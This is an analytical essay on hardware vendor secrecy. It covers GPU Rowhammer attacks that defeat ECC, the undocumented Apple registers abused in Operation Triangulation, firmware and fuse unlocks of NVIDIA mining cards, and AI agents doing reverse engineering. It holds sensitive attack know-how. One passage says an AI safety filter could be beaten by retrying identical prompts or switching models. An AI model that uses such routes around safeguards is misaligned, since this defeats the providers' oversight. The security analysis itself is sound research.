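The first four rates come from separate papers that used different tests, and individual cards vary a lot. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 17 A6000s in *GDDRHammer* and found flips on 16, at rates from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. GPUThor's rate is 151 times the GDDRHammer figure in the table, but only 28 times the rate on their most vulnerable card.

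The GPUThor team made a fairer comparison by running GPUHammer's method and its own on the same four cards. It tested four banks on each card, for 24 hours per bank.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor's method | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 2,602 times |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 143 times |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 987 times |
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 790 times |

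The old method found 30 times as many flips on the A5000 as on the A6000, in half the memory. Part of the early underestimate therefore came from testing too few cards. Anyone running GPUHammer's code on that A5000 in 2025 could have found those flips without new documentation. GeForge also produced more flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, than on an A6000 (1,171 versus 202), according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

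More flips also make an attack faster, because the attacker finds a useful one sooner. GPUThor repeated the page-table attack from GPUBreach on the A6000. The attack took about 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and about one minute with GPUThor's. But GPUThor caused no flips on several other GPUs, including the A10, L40 and A30, so the higher estimate applies to four models from one generation.

### The two undocumented behaviours

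Target row refresh can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker reads decoy rows to keep it from tracking the important ones next to the target. Most earlier GPU attacks read every row about equally often, so most of their reads went to decoys. Researchers already knew from CPU memory that reading some rows more often than others could cause many more bit flips, and two teams had tried this on GPUs without much success.

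Hu and colleagues found that reading the important rows more often usually produced fewer flips. They also tried patterns that lasted for two refresh intervals. A refresh interval is the time between two refresh commands, about 1.4 microseconds on the A6000, and each command refreshes only some of the rows. None of these patterns worked as well as the simple one, which the researchers concluded was best. They thought GPU memory's short refresh interval left too little room for decoys.

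Wan's *GeForge* also presented a new pattern, which covered three intervals but produced hardly more flips on the A6000 than GPUHammer had. The GPUThor team thinks the GPU merged most of GeForge's repeated reads, which would have made its pattern roughly equal again.

This merging was the first behaviour the GPUThor team had to work out. When a program asks for data from the same row several times in quick succession, the GPU may combine the requests and open the row only once. That saves time in ordinary programs, but Rowhammer works only if the row opens repeatedly. NVIDIA's programming guide describes merging at the first cache, where programmers can use it to speed up their code, but doesn't describe in enough detail what happens in the second cache or the memory controller.

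The researchers timed rounds of nine reads. A round took 484 nanoseconds when every read opened a row. Some arrangements of repeated reads took only 469 nanoseconds, a sign that the GPU had merged some of the reads. By comparing arrangements, they learned when merging happens and how to avoid it.

Avoiding it helped only slightly at first. On an A5000, reading the important row twice as often raised the average from 21 flips per bank to 32.5. Reading it even more often lowered the average again because too few decoys remained.

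The second behaviour was how often target row refresh acts, which earlier GPU teams had assumed was every refresh interval. The GPUThor team tried longer and longer patterns on a bit it already knew how to flip. The lengths that worked reliably were all factors of 72. The team inferred that the defence acts about once every 72 intervals, or roughly every 100 microseconds, so an attacker needs fewer decoys.

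Using both discoveries, the researchers could open the important rows up to 110,000 times before the memory refreshed their neighbours. This was 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer, which implies about 17,000 openings for the earlier attack. The weakest cells on the team's A6000 flip after about 12,300, so GPUHammer was barely strong enough to flip any. The low number of flips it found reflected the limits of the attack more than the strength of the memory.

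### Why error correction looked sufficient

NVIDIA doesn't disclose how ECC works on these cards. The GPUThor team inferred that it protects each 16 bytes of data separately, correcting one flipped bit and detecting two. An attacker therefore needs at least two flips in the same 16-byte block. If a bank has N blocks and an attacker flips n bits at random places, the expected number of pairs that share a block is

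n(n − 1) / 2N.

A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks. At GPUHammer's rate of two flips per bank, the chance of one such pair anywhere on the card is about 1 in 22,000. At the GDDRHammer rate in the table, the expected number for the whole card is about 0.2. At GPUThor's rate, the expected number is about 12 per bank. The team counted 53 double flips in four banks, or about 13 per bank, which is close to this estimate.

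The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flips, so a modest underestimate of flips leads to a large underestimate of ECC failures. With ECC turned off, the team found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks across the four models. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

The researchers could turn on ECC only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, because the company that rented them the other cards didn't allow it. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour, and one silent corruption, in which the program kept running with wrong data. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate for a single bank, with 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in a day.

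An uncorrectable error stops every program on these GPUs until somebody resets the card. An attacker could use this to crash a shared machine repeatedly, which the team estimated would make it unavailable about 23% of the time. Three bit flips in one block can be worse, because ECC can process them as a single error and flip a fourth bit that was correct.

The team also took over the host computer with ECC on. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after an uncorrectable error, which is long enough to use a corrupted page table. The silent corruption and 26 of the 94 errors were suitable for this. Finding a suitable location took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

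The version that used uncorrectable errors worked only with the host's IOMMU off. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach. The version that used silent corruption worked even with the IOMMU on, but the team had found only one such error.

NVIDIA had based its advice on the earlier results. Its July 2025 security notice, as quoted by The Hacker News, cited GPUHammer as showing that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". That was true of GPUHammer, but customers could easily read it as applying to all Rowhammer attacks. NVIDIA also recommended ECC to Hu and colleagues, who called it a stopgap because attackers had already bypassed ECC in CPU memory.

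The GPUThor team reported its findings to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA asked for an embargo until 25 August. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August, and the attack code was due for release on 15 November.

OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for scientists, summarised the new guidance for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but alongside an active IOMMU, memory-error monitoring, and a review of who shares each GPU. OSG wrote that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself". The problem had no CVE at that point, so an administrator who checked only the public catalogue would have missed it.

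Customers could have taken most of these precautions in 2025, but for 13 months those who relied on the first notice had little reason to do more than turn on ECC.

### The same mistake with CPU memory

Hu and colleagues recount that memory manufacturers introduced target row refresh with DDR4 and claimed they had solved Rowhammer. In 2020, researchers reconstructed enough of the secret design to build an attack called TRRespass, which used many rows at once to overwhelm the defence. It caused bit flips on roughly 30% of the DDR4 modules they tested.

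In 2021 another team published a method for uncovering how these hidden defences behave, and in 2022 an attack called Blacksmith used unequal patterns to flip bits on a wider range of modules, with up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. The TRRespass result could therefore have wrongly suggested that the other 70% were safe. GPU research followed the same sequence, with GPUHammer corresponding to TRRespass and GPUThor to Blacksmith.

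NVIDIA and its customers therefore had good reason in 2025 to expect stronger attacks. The GPUHammer project page also reported that the weakest cells flipped after about 12,000 row openings, much as in DDR4. Anyone who compared these public figures could have suspected that GPU memory was about as fragile as CPU memory and that better attack patterns would expose this, even though the missing documentation hid how to build them.

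Even a published defence may go unused. The public standards for DDR5 and GDDR6 describe a feature called refresh management, which gives a memory chip extra time to protect its rows during heavy use. Hu and colleagues cite studies showing that CPUs with DDR5 don't use it.

### Why GPU attacks came eleven years later

The first Rowhammer paper appeared in 2014, but nobody demonstrated bit flips on a discrete GPU (one separate from the CPU) until 2025. Missing documentation is one possible reason, since the GPUHammer team had to work out the memory layout by timing memory accesses. But GPUs are also harder to attack for other reasons, which documentation would not change.

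GPU memory responds slowly. A read takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 on a CPU, according to Hu and colleagues. They calculated that a program reading one row at a time, with enough decoys to get past the defence, would open each row fewer than 6,000 times before a refresh, well below the number needed for a bit flip. The attacker therefore has to use many threads at once, and the GPU runs them in an unpredictable order. Hu and colleagues also point out that GPU memory has a shorter refresh interval than DDR4.

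Researchers probably also had less reason to try. CPU memory was an easier target, and GPUs have become much more attractive to attackers since companies began using them to run valuable AI models.

Two results during the eleven years had already shown that the problem wasn't limited to CPUs. In 2018, researchers used a phone's built-in graphics processor to flip bits in the phone's main memory, and in 2023 others found Rowhammer flips in HBM2, a type of memory used in data-centre GPUs.

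AMD has published instruction-set manuals for its GPUs for many years, so if missing manuals had been the main obstacle, researchers might have succeeded on AMD hardware first. The first bit flips on a discrete GPU were on an NVIDIA card. The comparison is weak, because fewer researchers work with AMD's GPUs, and memory manufacturers keep their defences secret whether the chips go into AMD or NVIDIA cards. Secrecy seems to explain the low flip counts of 2025 and early 2026 better than it explains the whole delay.

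### Who was kept in the dark

Critics of secrecy can point out that Hu and colleagues tried to measure the worst case and still greatly underestimated it. With a description of request merging and the defence's schedule, they might have found the stronger attack months earlier, and NVIDIA could then have corrected its advice sooner.

Supporters of secrecy can use the same facts to argue that it worked. If two teams of specialists tried unequal patterns and failed, most criminals would probably have failed too. ECC stopped every published GPU Rowhammer attack until GPUThor. Researchers ended that protection and planned to release their code.

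Both arguments can be partly right, but the first is the better supported explanation for why the published estimate was so low. Whether the secrecy did more harm than good depends on what the companies and any private attackers already knew, and there is little public evidence about either.

NVIDIA designed the memory controller, so its engineers presumably knew how it merged requests. Samsung made the memory on the team's A6000 and presumably knew the defence's schedule. GPUThor needed both pieces of information, and neither company has said whether it combined them in a test. Internal test results from before July 2025 would help to settle the matter:

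| What the records might show | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA had seen high flip rates | NVIDIA knew about a risk that its advice didn't mention |
| Samsung had seen them but hadn't told NVIDIA | Secrecy between the companies misled NVIDIA as well as its customers |
| Neither company had run such a test | The vendors' own testers had missed what four outside researchers found |
| The companies knew and were already fixing later products | Secrecy gave them time for a quiet repair |

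The last possibility deserves attention because neither Hu and colleagues nor the GPUThor team found any bit flips on the newer Ada generation. The companies may have improved the defence after finding the weakness themselves, or they may simply have adopted a newer type of memory. Records of when and why they changed the design could show which explanation is correct.

Cloud operators could look for signs that attackers had found the method first. A GPU with ECC on counts the errors it corrects, and its driver logs those it can't correct, so an unexplained cluster of errors before August 2026 would be suspicious. But the search could easily miss an attack, because several cloud GPUs have ECC off by default and would have no such records.

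## Does secrecy keep out capable attackers?

There is no public evidence that anyone attacked GPUs with GPUThor's method before August 2026. But the attackers behind the spyware campaign Operation Triangulation clearly knew more about undocumented hardware than outside researchers did. They took over iPhones with the help of a chip feature that appears nowhere in Apple's public documents. Attackers can also get past secrecy by stealing the vendor's files, and anyone can now use AI to do some of the reverse engineering.

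### Undocumented registers in Apple chips

The security company Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation, an attack on iPhones, after it noticed suspicious traffic from phones on its own office Wi-Fi. The attackers sent the victim an iMessage with a malicious attachment, which the phone processed without showing anything on the screen, and then used four previously unknown flaws to take over the phone (Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin, 2023).

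Three of the flaws were in software and let the attackers read and write the phone's memory, but a hardware protection still guarded the most sensitive parts of the kernel. The attackers got past it with undocumented control registers. When they sent data to these registers in the right form, the chip wrote it to memory without applying the protection.

Larin searched Apple's firmware, its public source code and the files that list a phone's hardware, but found no mention of the registers. He worked out that they belonged to the GPU's coprocessor, a small processor that helps run the GPU, because their addresses were next to those of its known registers. When he tried to use the unknown registers, the coprocessor crashed. An M1 Mac had the same feature, but macOS didn't use it during his test.

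The attackers had to know that the feature existed, where its registers were, what each one did and in what order to use them. They also had to calculate a 20-bit code for each piece of data. Larin and colleagues first thought the code was a secret hash that Apple had added for security. Less than two weeks after they published, the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised it as an error-correcting code, so it had kept people out only because they didn't know the formula. The feature uses such a code, so it probably gives direct access to a cache, perhaps for testing.

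No outsider has explained how the attackers learned this. They could have found the formula by trial and error, but only if they already knew about the feature and its registers. Apple may have revealed the details by mistake in an old release. Larin once found a similar feature in PlayStation disc drives because earlier firmware used it, but he doubts that the attackers found Apple's that way. Theft or help from an insider would also fit the facts.

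Apple's fix, in iOS 16.6, stops software from reaching the registers, but Apple could make it only after somebody caught the attackers.

In the iPhone case, secrecy failed against a very capable attacker while it was still working against everyone else. The exploit supported five generations of iPhone chips, starting with the A12 from 2018, and outside researchers apparently knew nothing about the hidden feature until they took the spyware apart. Larin and colleagues conclude that "sooner or later, all secrets are revealed," but one case can't establish that, because hidden features that nobody has found leave no record.

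### How the exploit reached criminals

The exploit later spread to people who probably couldn't have developed it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, one of which uses the undocumented registers. Google saw three groups use the kit in 2025.

| When Google saw the kit | Who was using it | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | Carefully selected people |
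| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | A group in China that wanted money | Anyone who opened its fake finance websites on an iPhone |

The last group used the kit to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

Kaspersky's *Coruna* adds that the kit contains an updated version of the original Triangulation exploit. The shared code suggests that the kit's developers had the original and didn't need Kaspersky's earlier article about it. However, that article gave enough detail for other researchers to write their own versions, so criminals could have done the same.

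Somebody did the reverse engineering once, and later users had to do little or none of it. Secrecy may still have given defenders some time. When the criminals got the kit, Apple's fix for the registers was more than two years old, so that exploit worked only on phones whose owners hadn't installed it.

The kit's developers didn't depend on this one secret, because the kit also had four other ways past the same memory protection. Apple didn't fix the last of them until iOS 17.5.

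### The hidden memory in a mining card

Attackers can sometimes uncover a chip's secrets without a government's budget. In 2026, hobbyists and independent researchers restored functions that NVIDIA had disabled on the CMP 170HX, a 2021 card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card has the same processor as the A100, a much more expensive data-centre GPU. NVIDIA sold the CMP 170HX with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory, although the package contained far more.

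The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported in August that a free program had increased the usable memory of the 8-gigabyte card to 64 gigabytes and of the 10-gigabyte card to 40. The cards cost about $250, and a memory shortage had made other options very expensive.

Before Krohn's group could unlock the mining card's memory in software, they had to find out why it was unavailable. The memory could have been defective, or NVIDIA could have disabled it permanently in the chip or reversibly in firmware. The group tested the card's firmware on an engineering sample of the A100 and concluded that the firmware imposed the limits (Krohn, 2026, *FACEB13D exploit*).

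The group then had to read encrypted firmware. NVIDIA also ships a test version of each piece of code, and the group guessed the key that protected the test version. Once they could read the code, they found a bug that let them run their own instructions. NVIDIA had kept the design secret but protected it with a poor key, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle that security should depend on the key rather than on a secret design.

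Krohn's group described 64 gigabytes as all the usable memory. In November, a researcher who publishes as Kate showed that most 8-gigabyte cards had more. Kate (2026) explains in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that NVIDIA also restricts the chip with fuses, tiny parts that it can burn once to record a permanent setting. Burning more fuses can remove restrictions on this chip, although it should only add them, since nobody can cheaply undo a burned fuse.

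Kate had to discover this weakness and work out how the chip reads its fuses when it starts. She then interfered with the power supply to get past the lock on the fuses. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that Kate reached the full 80 gigabytes on nine of the ten cards she examined. Her modified card also beat a retail A100 by 18% in an arithmetic speed test, though Amir (2026) points out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that this was a single benchmark.

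Kate told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing it, and one of her reasons for publishing was that another researcher had already found it independently. This is also slight evidence against Rescorla's suggestion that two people rarely find the same flaw. But both researchers had the same strong reason to study this chip, and rediscovery may be much rarer for a part that nobody wants to unlock.

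Others copied the result quickly. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a developer adapted the method to a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a cheap hobbyist circuit board. A hobbyist who had worked for nearly 15 hours with AI coding tools announced success five days after Kate's article. Other owners also succeeded, but some failed while programming the fuses.

All these people owned the cards and could open them, replace the firmware or attach wires. Someone who rents an A100 in the cloud can't do any of this, and nobody in these projects stole another user's data. The fuse flaw would be more useful to someone who handles a GPU before the customer does, such as a dishonest supplier, because NVIDIA also uses fuses for security. Kate didn't test such an attack.

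The restrictions also lasted about five years, which was probably long enough for NVIDIA, since they protected its prices while the cards were on sale. People put much more effort into removing the restrictions once memory became scarce. A secret that protects customers' data has to last as long as the chips stay in use, and its value to an attacker can also rise suddenly.

The remaining restrictions may not be safe either. According to KOCPC, a technology site, the paper behind the software unlock listed them as "no method found" rather than as unbreakable.

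### Stolen documents

Attackers can steal a vendor's confidential files instead of reverse engineering its hardware. In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA confirmed that the group had taken employees' passwords and some proprietary information. The hackers threatened to release driver code, firmware and a way around the limits on cryptocurrency mining, according to TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code*. It is unclear how much the stolen files revealed about the hardware, or whether any later attack depended on them.

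A TechPowerUp forum member hoped the hackers would publish everything but worried that criminals would use the files to write malicious firmware. Firmware signatures should stop such firmware from running as long as the signing keys stay secret. NVIDIA could change the stolen passwords, which made them better secrets than the chip designs by Kerckhoffs's standard.

An employee committed the second theft. In January 2026, a US federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied confidential files to his personal cloud account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described how Google's TPU chips and GPU systems work, along with the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

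The prosecution was about building competing AI systems, and there is no public sign that anyone used the files to look for security flaws. But the files contained the kind of information Google withholds from everyone who rents a TPU. A government that obtained such files could start looking for flaws with nearly the same documentation as Google's own testers.

External researchers can't use the same stolen files. Under US law, using a trade secret can be illegal if you know it was stolen, while taking apart a product you bought is generally a lawful way to learn how it works. Universities and conferences are also unlikely to accept research based on stolen documents. In *Statements*, Bryngelson says he reverse-engineered Apple's Neural Engine under the usual conditions: he worked on his own hardware, for research and interoperability, and redistributed none of Apple's code.

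Under the earlier extension of Anderson's model, a theft can leave the public worse off than either full secrecy or full publication. A vendor can't easily tell whether a theft has happened, because a careful thief, unlike Lapsus$, won't announce it.

### AI and the Neural Engine

AI can now do some of the work of reverse engineering. One early example is a 2026 project on the Neural Engine in Apple's M4 chip. A person called maderix and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked together on the reverse engineering, measurements and code, according to a project statement quoted in zdw's Hacker News thread, *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 1*.

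Apple advertises 38 trillion operations per second for this engine. In *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, maderix measured about 19 trillion with 16-bit numbers and found that 8-bit numbers were no faster. Apple seems to have followed an industry convention of counting each 8-bit operation as two. The engine apparently converts 8-bit numbers to 16-bit ones before it calculates, so using them saves memory but doesn't speed up the calculation.

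Some of the project's conclusions are weaker. maderix estimated that the engine has about 32 megabytes of on-chip memory, because it ran well on a task needing 24 megabytes and slowed down on one needing 96. Those two results alone would fit any size in between. A reader in the Hacker News thread asked how someone without expertise could know whether Claude had made a mistake. Another reader, who had worked on Apple's developer tools, praised the project.

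To address the problem of trust, Bryngelson labelled every important claim in his guide to the engine as measured on a real chip, read from Apple's decompiled software, or predicted but not yet confirmed. The labels matter because these sources can conflict. Apple's software lists three-dimensional convolution, a common image-processing operation, among the engine's abilities, but the operation never reached the engine when Bryngelson tried it.

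The two projects produced the kind of information a security researcher would need first, including the 93 commands that the engine's firmware accepts, though neither project looked for security flaws.

### How often AI gets hidden hardware right

*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu et al., 2026) measured how accurately AI can infer the internal design of CPUs. Its system uses five AI agents, one each to design experiments, review them, write test programs, diagnose failures and interpret results. The researchers gave it 26 questions relevant to Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way CPUs predict which instructions to run next. One question was how many return addresses a CPU stores.

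| CPU | Questions with known answers | Correct on an average attempt | Correct at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C910, a commercial chip | 16 | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Simulated CPU | 20 | 83.0% | 100% |
| SiFive P550, a commercial chip | None | Not scored | Not scored |

On the P550, the system answered 23 of the 26 questions, but nobody could check how many answers were right. The researchers could score its answers on the C910 largely because that chip's design is public, so the AI model may have seen some of the answers in its training data. That probably doesn't explain much of the result, since a single agent with the same model got only 17.5% right, and the full system did equally well on the simulated CPU, whose settings the researchers had hidden.

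The agents also tended to draw conclusions too early. In one test, they had to find out whether the simulated CPU prefetches data, meaning that it loads data before a program requests it. They wrongly concluded that it did because reading data in order was more than twice as fast as reading it in random order. Prefetching was switched off, so the speed difference must have had another cause.

Lyu and colleagues therefore added a program that makes the agents state in advance what result they would expect if each possible answer were true. The program rejects a conclusion if the experiment hasn't ruled out the alternatives. In the prefetching test, it made the agents check whether data the test code had never requested was already in the cache. The data was almost never there, and the agents changed their answer. On the C910, this check raised the success rate from 68.8% to 81.3%.

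Even with the check, the system failed all five attempts at one C910 question, about how far the CPU executes along a wrongly predicted path. Lyu and colleagues haven't tested it on GPUs, where thousands of threads and uneven memory delays make timings harder to interpret.

There is still little research on AI and GPU hardware. The hobbyist who modified a mining card in 15 hours is a useful example, but he followed a published method. Saroiu and colleagues' agents defeated weak Rowhammer defences without needing the full design, which is closer to what someone attacking a GPU's memory would have to do.

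### Recovering a chip from its layout

A thief who obtains a chip's layout, a drawing of its physical parts, might still not know what the circuits do. *HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could work this out. The agents received circuits designed for the study, with names and other helpful labels removed. Their tasks included finding planted defects and writing a driver for an undocumented component.

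In a separate case study, Claude Opus 5.5 reconstructed a working description of a small AI accelerator circuit from its layout alone in under ten minutes. The reconstruction matched the original in all 250,000-plus simulated clock cycles. Claude also found and fixed an error in its own work.

That circuit performs one step of a neural network and has about 1,900 logic gates, while a data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors. The result also covers only the last stage of a real attack. Even with the help of AI, an attacker who has a chip but not its layout file would first have to strip the chip's layers one at a time and photograph them under a microscope. The study is therefore more worrying if the attacker can steal the layout file.

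In the main experiment, the agents found all the planted defects in two of the four valid runs that started from a layout, and in three of the five that started from a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and connections. Zhou and colleagues also rearranged the circuit to make it harder to understand without changing what it did, but this didn't noticeably slow the agents. Each condition had only 4 to 10 valid runs, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

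Reading code is a different skill and matters more for firmware. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 puzzles that require analysing a compiled program to find a hidden phrase. On hard puzzles, the models usually recovered the program's structure but failed to understand what it did. Giving them more time or a larger budget seldom helped. Some models could also give the answers to well-known puzzles from the description alone, so success rates on public puzzles partly measure memorisation.

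These models were from the Claude and GPT-5 families, and Zhou and colleagues were already using a GPT-6.1 model. The limits *Reveree* found may therefore be out of date, but they suggest that an attacker can't always get a better result by spending more.

### Whom secrecy still deters

The table below shows how profits change for the criminal, the group and the researcher as reverse engineering gets cheaper. In the earlier example of the criminal and the group, an attack cost $50,000 plus $200,000 for reverse engineering. The researcher hoped for a $60,000 bounty. All the figures are invented.

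| | Reverse engineering costs $200,000 | It costs $30,000 | It costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants an AI model | $4,750,000 | $4,920,000 | $4,945,000 |
| Criminal | −$150,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| Researcher | −$190,000 | −$20,000 | $5,000 |

Secrecy never deters the group. As the cost falls, the criminal profits before the researcher does, because crime pays more than the bounty. Real bounties can be much smaller than the one in this example. Google paid $600 for GPUBreach. But many researchers have a salary or a grant and want to publish, so they will do work that a bounty alone wouldn't cover.

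Secrecy probably still deters people with little money and no special interest in a particular chip. It also deters criminals who could use a finished exploit but couldn't write one, until somebody sells or gives them one. And it slows down anyone who can only rent the hardware.

Secrecy is a poor defence against intelligence agencies, the companies that sell them spyware, or anyone with stolen design files. These are also the attackers most likely to want a valuable AI model. Secrecy may slow them down, but a vendor can't know by how much.

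AI will probably reduce the number of people whom secrecy deters. It is hard to say how fast, because *ProcReverser* and *HWRE-BENCH* report success rates but don't compare AI's cost with that of human experts. The hardest part of the Triangulation exploit may have been learning that there was something to look for. Neither study tests whether AI can do that, because Lyu and colleagues supplied the questions, and Zhou and colleagues told their agents how many defects to find.

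### Whether defenders gain as much from AI

Zhou and colleagues argue that measuring how much effort reverse engineering takes helps defenders more than attackers, because chip designers learn which protections still work. That is a good reason to measure it, but it doesn't show that defenders also benefit more than attackers when reverse engineering gets easier.

External researchers could gain a lot from AI, because few of them study GPUs and it could take over much of the slow work of writing tests and adapting them to each new generation. They could test a newly published CPU attack on several GPUs in days, which might now take them months. They could also analyse captured spyware faster. Kaspersky's investigation lasted more than six months, and its researchers still misread the error-correcting code until an outsider corrected them.

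Attackers, however, can tolerate more mistakes than defenders, as they can with maps of memory rows. If an AI system gives five different answers to a question about a chip, an attacker can try an exploit based on each and keep the one that works. A success rate of 81.3% may be good enough for an attacker, but a defence based on 16 such answers would probably contain about three mistakes. AI doesn't shorten work limited by the hardware's speed, such as an eight-week search of one card's memory for bit flips.

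The rules affect the two sides differently as well. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the AI provider's safety filter stopped 7 of 44 attempts by GPT-6.1 to find defects in a circuit the researchers had designed themselves. The filter blocked some attempts and allowed others with identical instructions, so an attacker could try again. It never stopped the study's other model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers can switch models too, but some have to follow an employer's rules about which ones they use.

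The extension of Anderson's model gives a rough estimate of how much more testing defenders would need if AI made up for some of the missing documentation. In the invented example, missing documentation made testing five times slower, and an attacker without the design needed 55,000 hours to find a flaw. If AI cut the slowdown from five times to two, the attacker would need only 25,000 hours. Outsiders would have to increase their testing from 5,000 to 35,000 hours to bring the attacker's time back to 55,000.

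A sevenfold increase, which is possible if AI agents do most of the testing, would also raise the time an attacker with a stolen design needs from 11,000 hours to 27,500, because outsiders would have found more of the flaws first. But the model assumes that each flaw is fixed immediately. An attacker can use a discovery the same day, while the report of the shared cache in NVIDIA's partitions was still unanswered when the finding was published.

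## What the thin vulnerability record of TPUs and Trainium shows

Researchers have published many attacks on NVIDIA's GPUs, but the public record of vulnerabilities in Google's data-centre TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips is almost empty. This could mean that secrecy works, that few outsiders have examined the chips, or that the companies have fixed flaws without announcing them.

### What the record contains

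Four keyword web searches for Amazon's chips and one for Google's Cloud TPUs, all on 6 December 2026, found no CVE for any of the data-centre chips. The searches did not cover the CVE catalogue itself, so a CVE may still exist, especially for TPUs.

Amazon publishes many CVEs for its other products. stack.watch's *Aws Amazon Aws*, a page that collects vulnerability reports, counts 209 for AWS in 2026, up from 46 in 2025. These totals are rough because they include flaws in software that Amazon didn't write, such as PHP and the Linux kernel. Most of the recent entries are for software that anyone can download, such as database connectors and command-line tools. None of the entries listed between mid-October and mid-November 2026 concerns Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium and Inferentia.

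A cloud company can repair its own machines without asking customers to do anything, so it has less need to publish the flaw. But Amazon and Google have both published notices anyway. In October 2026 a CVE appeared for a flaw in Amazon's Athena query service that could have let one customer read the text of another's queries. Amazon had fixed it two weeks earlier. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) include a July notice about flaws in VMware software that Google was patching itself. Nobody outside the companies knows how many repairs they leave unannounced.

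The little that is public about Amazon's chips concerns different layers:

| Layer | Public record for Trainium and Inferentia | Is it a security flaw specific to these chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | A hardware bug that affects reports of numerical errors | Specific to the chips, but Amazon doesn't call it a security flaw |
| Firmware | Nothing turned up | – |
| Driver | Three flaws reported by an outside researcher | Yes |
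| General software | Linux kernel flaws in Amazon's ready-made machine images | No |

A keyword search for an accelerator's name can return flaws that are not in the accelerator. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) mentions Trainium and Inferentia only because Amazon supplies customers of those chips with disk images that contain Linux, which had the flaws. The same flaws affected many other Amazon services and would have been just as serious on a machine with no accelerator.

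A hardware bug in Amazon's chips makes numerical errors "sticky" and can produce false reports, according to AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Runtime* (2026). Amazon turned the reports off by default in July 2025. The notes don't explain how long an error persists or what clears it. A security researcher would want to know, because anything one program leaves behind in a chip could reveal something to the next program.

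### Driver flaws without a CVE number

The best evidence about Trainium's security comes from its driver, whose source code is public. In February 2026, Amazon fixed three flaws that Shaul Ben Hai of the security company SentinelOne had reported. In each case, the driver didn't properly check values that a program passed to it.

| What the driver failed to check | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Input to commands that move data | The operating system crashes and the customer has to restart the machine |
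| Which hardware register a program wants to read | The program reaches registers outside the permitted range |
| Whether an address calculation has passed the largest 64-bit number | The result starts again from zero, looks valid, and lets the program reach memory outside its limits |

AWS thanked Ben Hai in the release notes but gave no CVE number or severity rating there. It also didn't explain what an attacker could have done with the second and third flaws. The driver runs inside the machine a customer rents, so the flaws matter most when several users share that machine. Nothing in the notes suggests that one AWS customer could have reached another's data.

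dbugs' *Shaul Ben-Hai*, an entry in a vulnerability database, credits him with one CVE, for a flaw in an Amazon storage driver, and none for Neuron. The database may be incomplete, but it fits the release notes.

Similar mistakes in other companies' drivers did get CVEs. AWS's *CVE-2026-24193* (2026) describes an NVIDIA driver flaw that lets an attacker write outside the intended memory. AWS's *CVE-2026-20786* (2026) describes a flaw in Intel's driver for its neural processing unit, a small AI accelerator, that allowed reads outside the intended memory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-23288* (2026) records that AMD's driver for its own small accelerator could write past the end of a command slot.

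Whether a flaw gets a CVE depends partly on who is responsible for assigning it. AMD's accelerator driver is part of the Linux kernel, and the Linux project assigned that CVE. Amazon distributes the Neuron driver separately, so the Linux project wouldn't normally assign CVEs for it. Amazon can assign its own, and often does, according to records collected by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre. It has also published a bulletin about its developer kit for FPGAs (chips whose circuits customers can configure), crediting an outside researcher. So Amazon doesn't seem to exclude accelerator flaws from its bulletins as a general policy, and it hasn't publicly explained why it treated the Neuron flaws differently.

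Amazon lists other memory mistakes in the Neuron software as ordinary bugs. In May 2026 it fixed one that released the same memory twice and another that could read past the end of a list. Mistakes of this kind can be harmless or can let an attacker take control of a machine, and a one-line description isn't enough to tell which.

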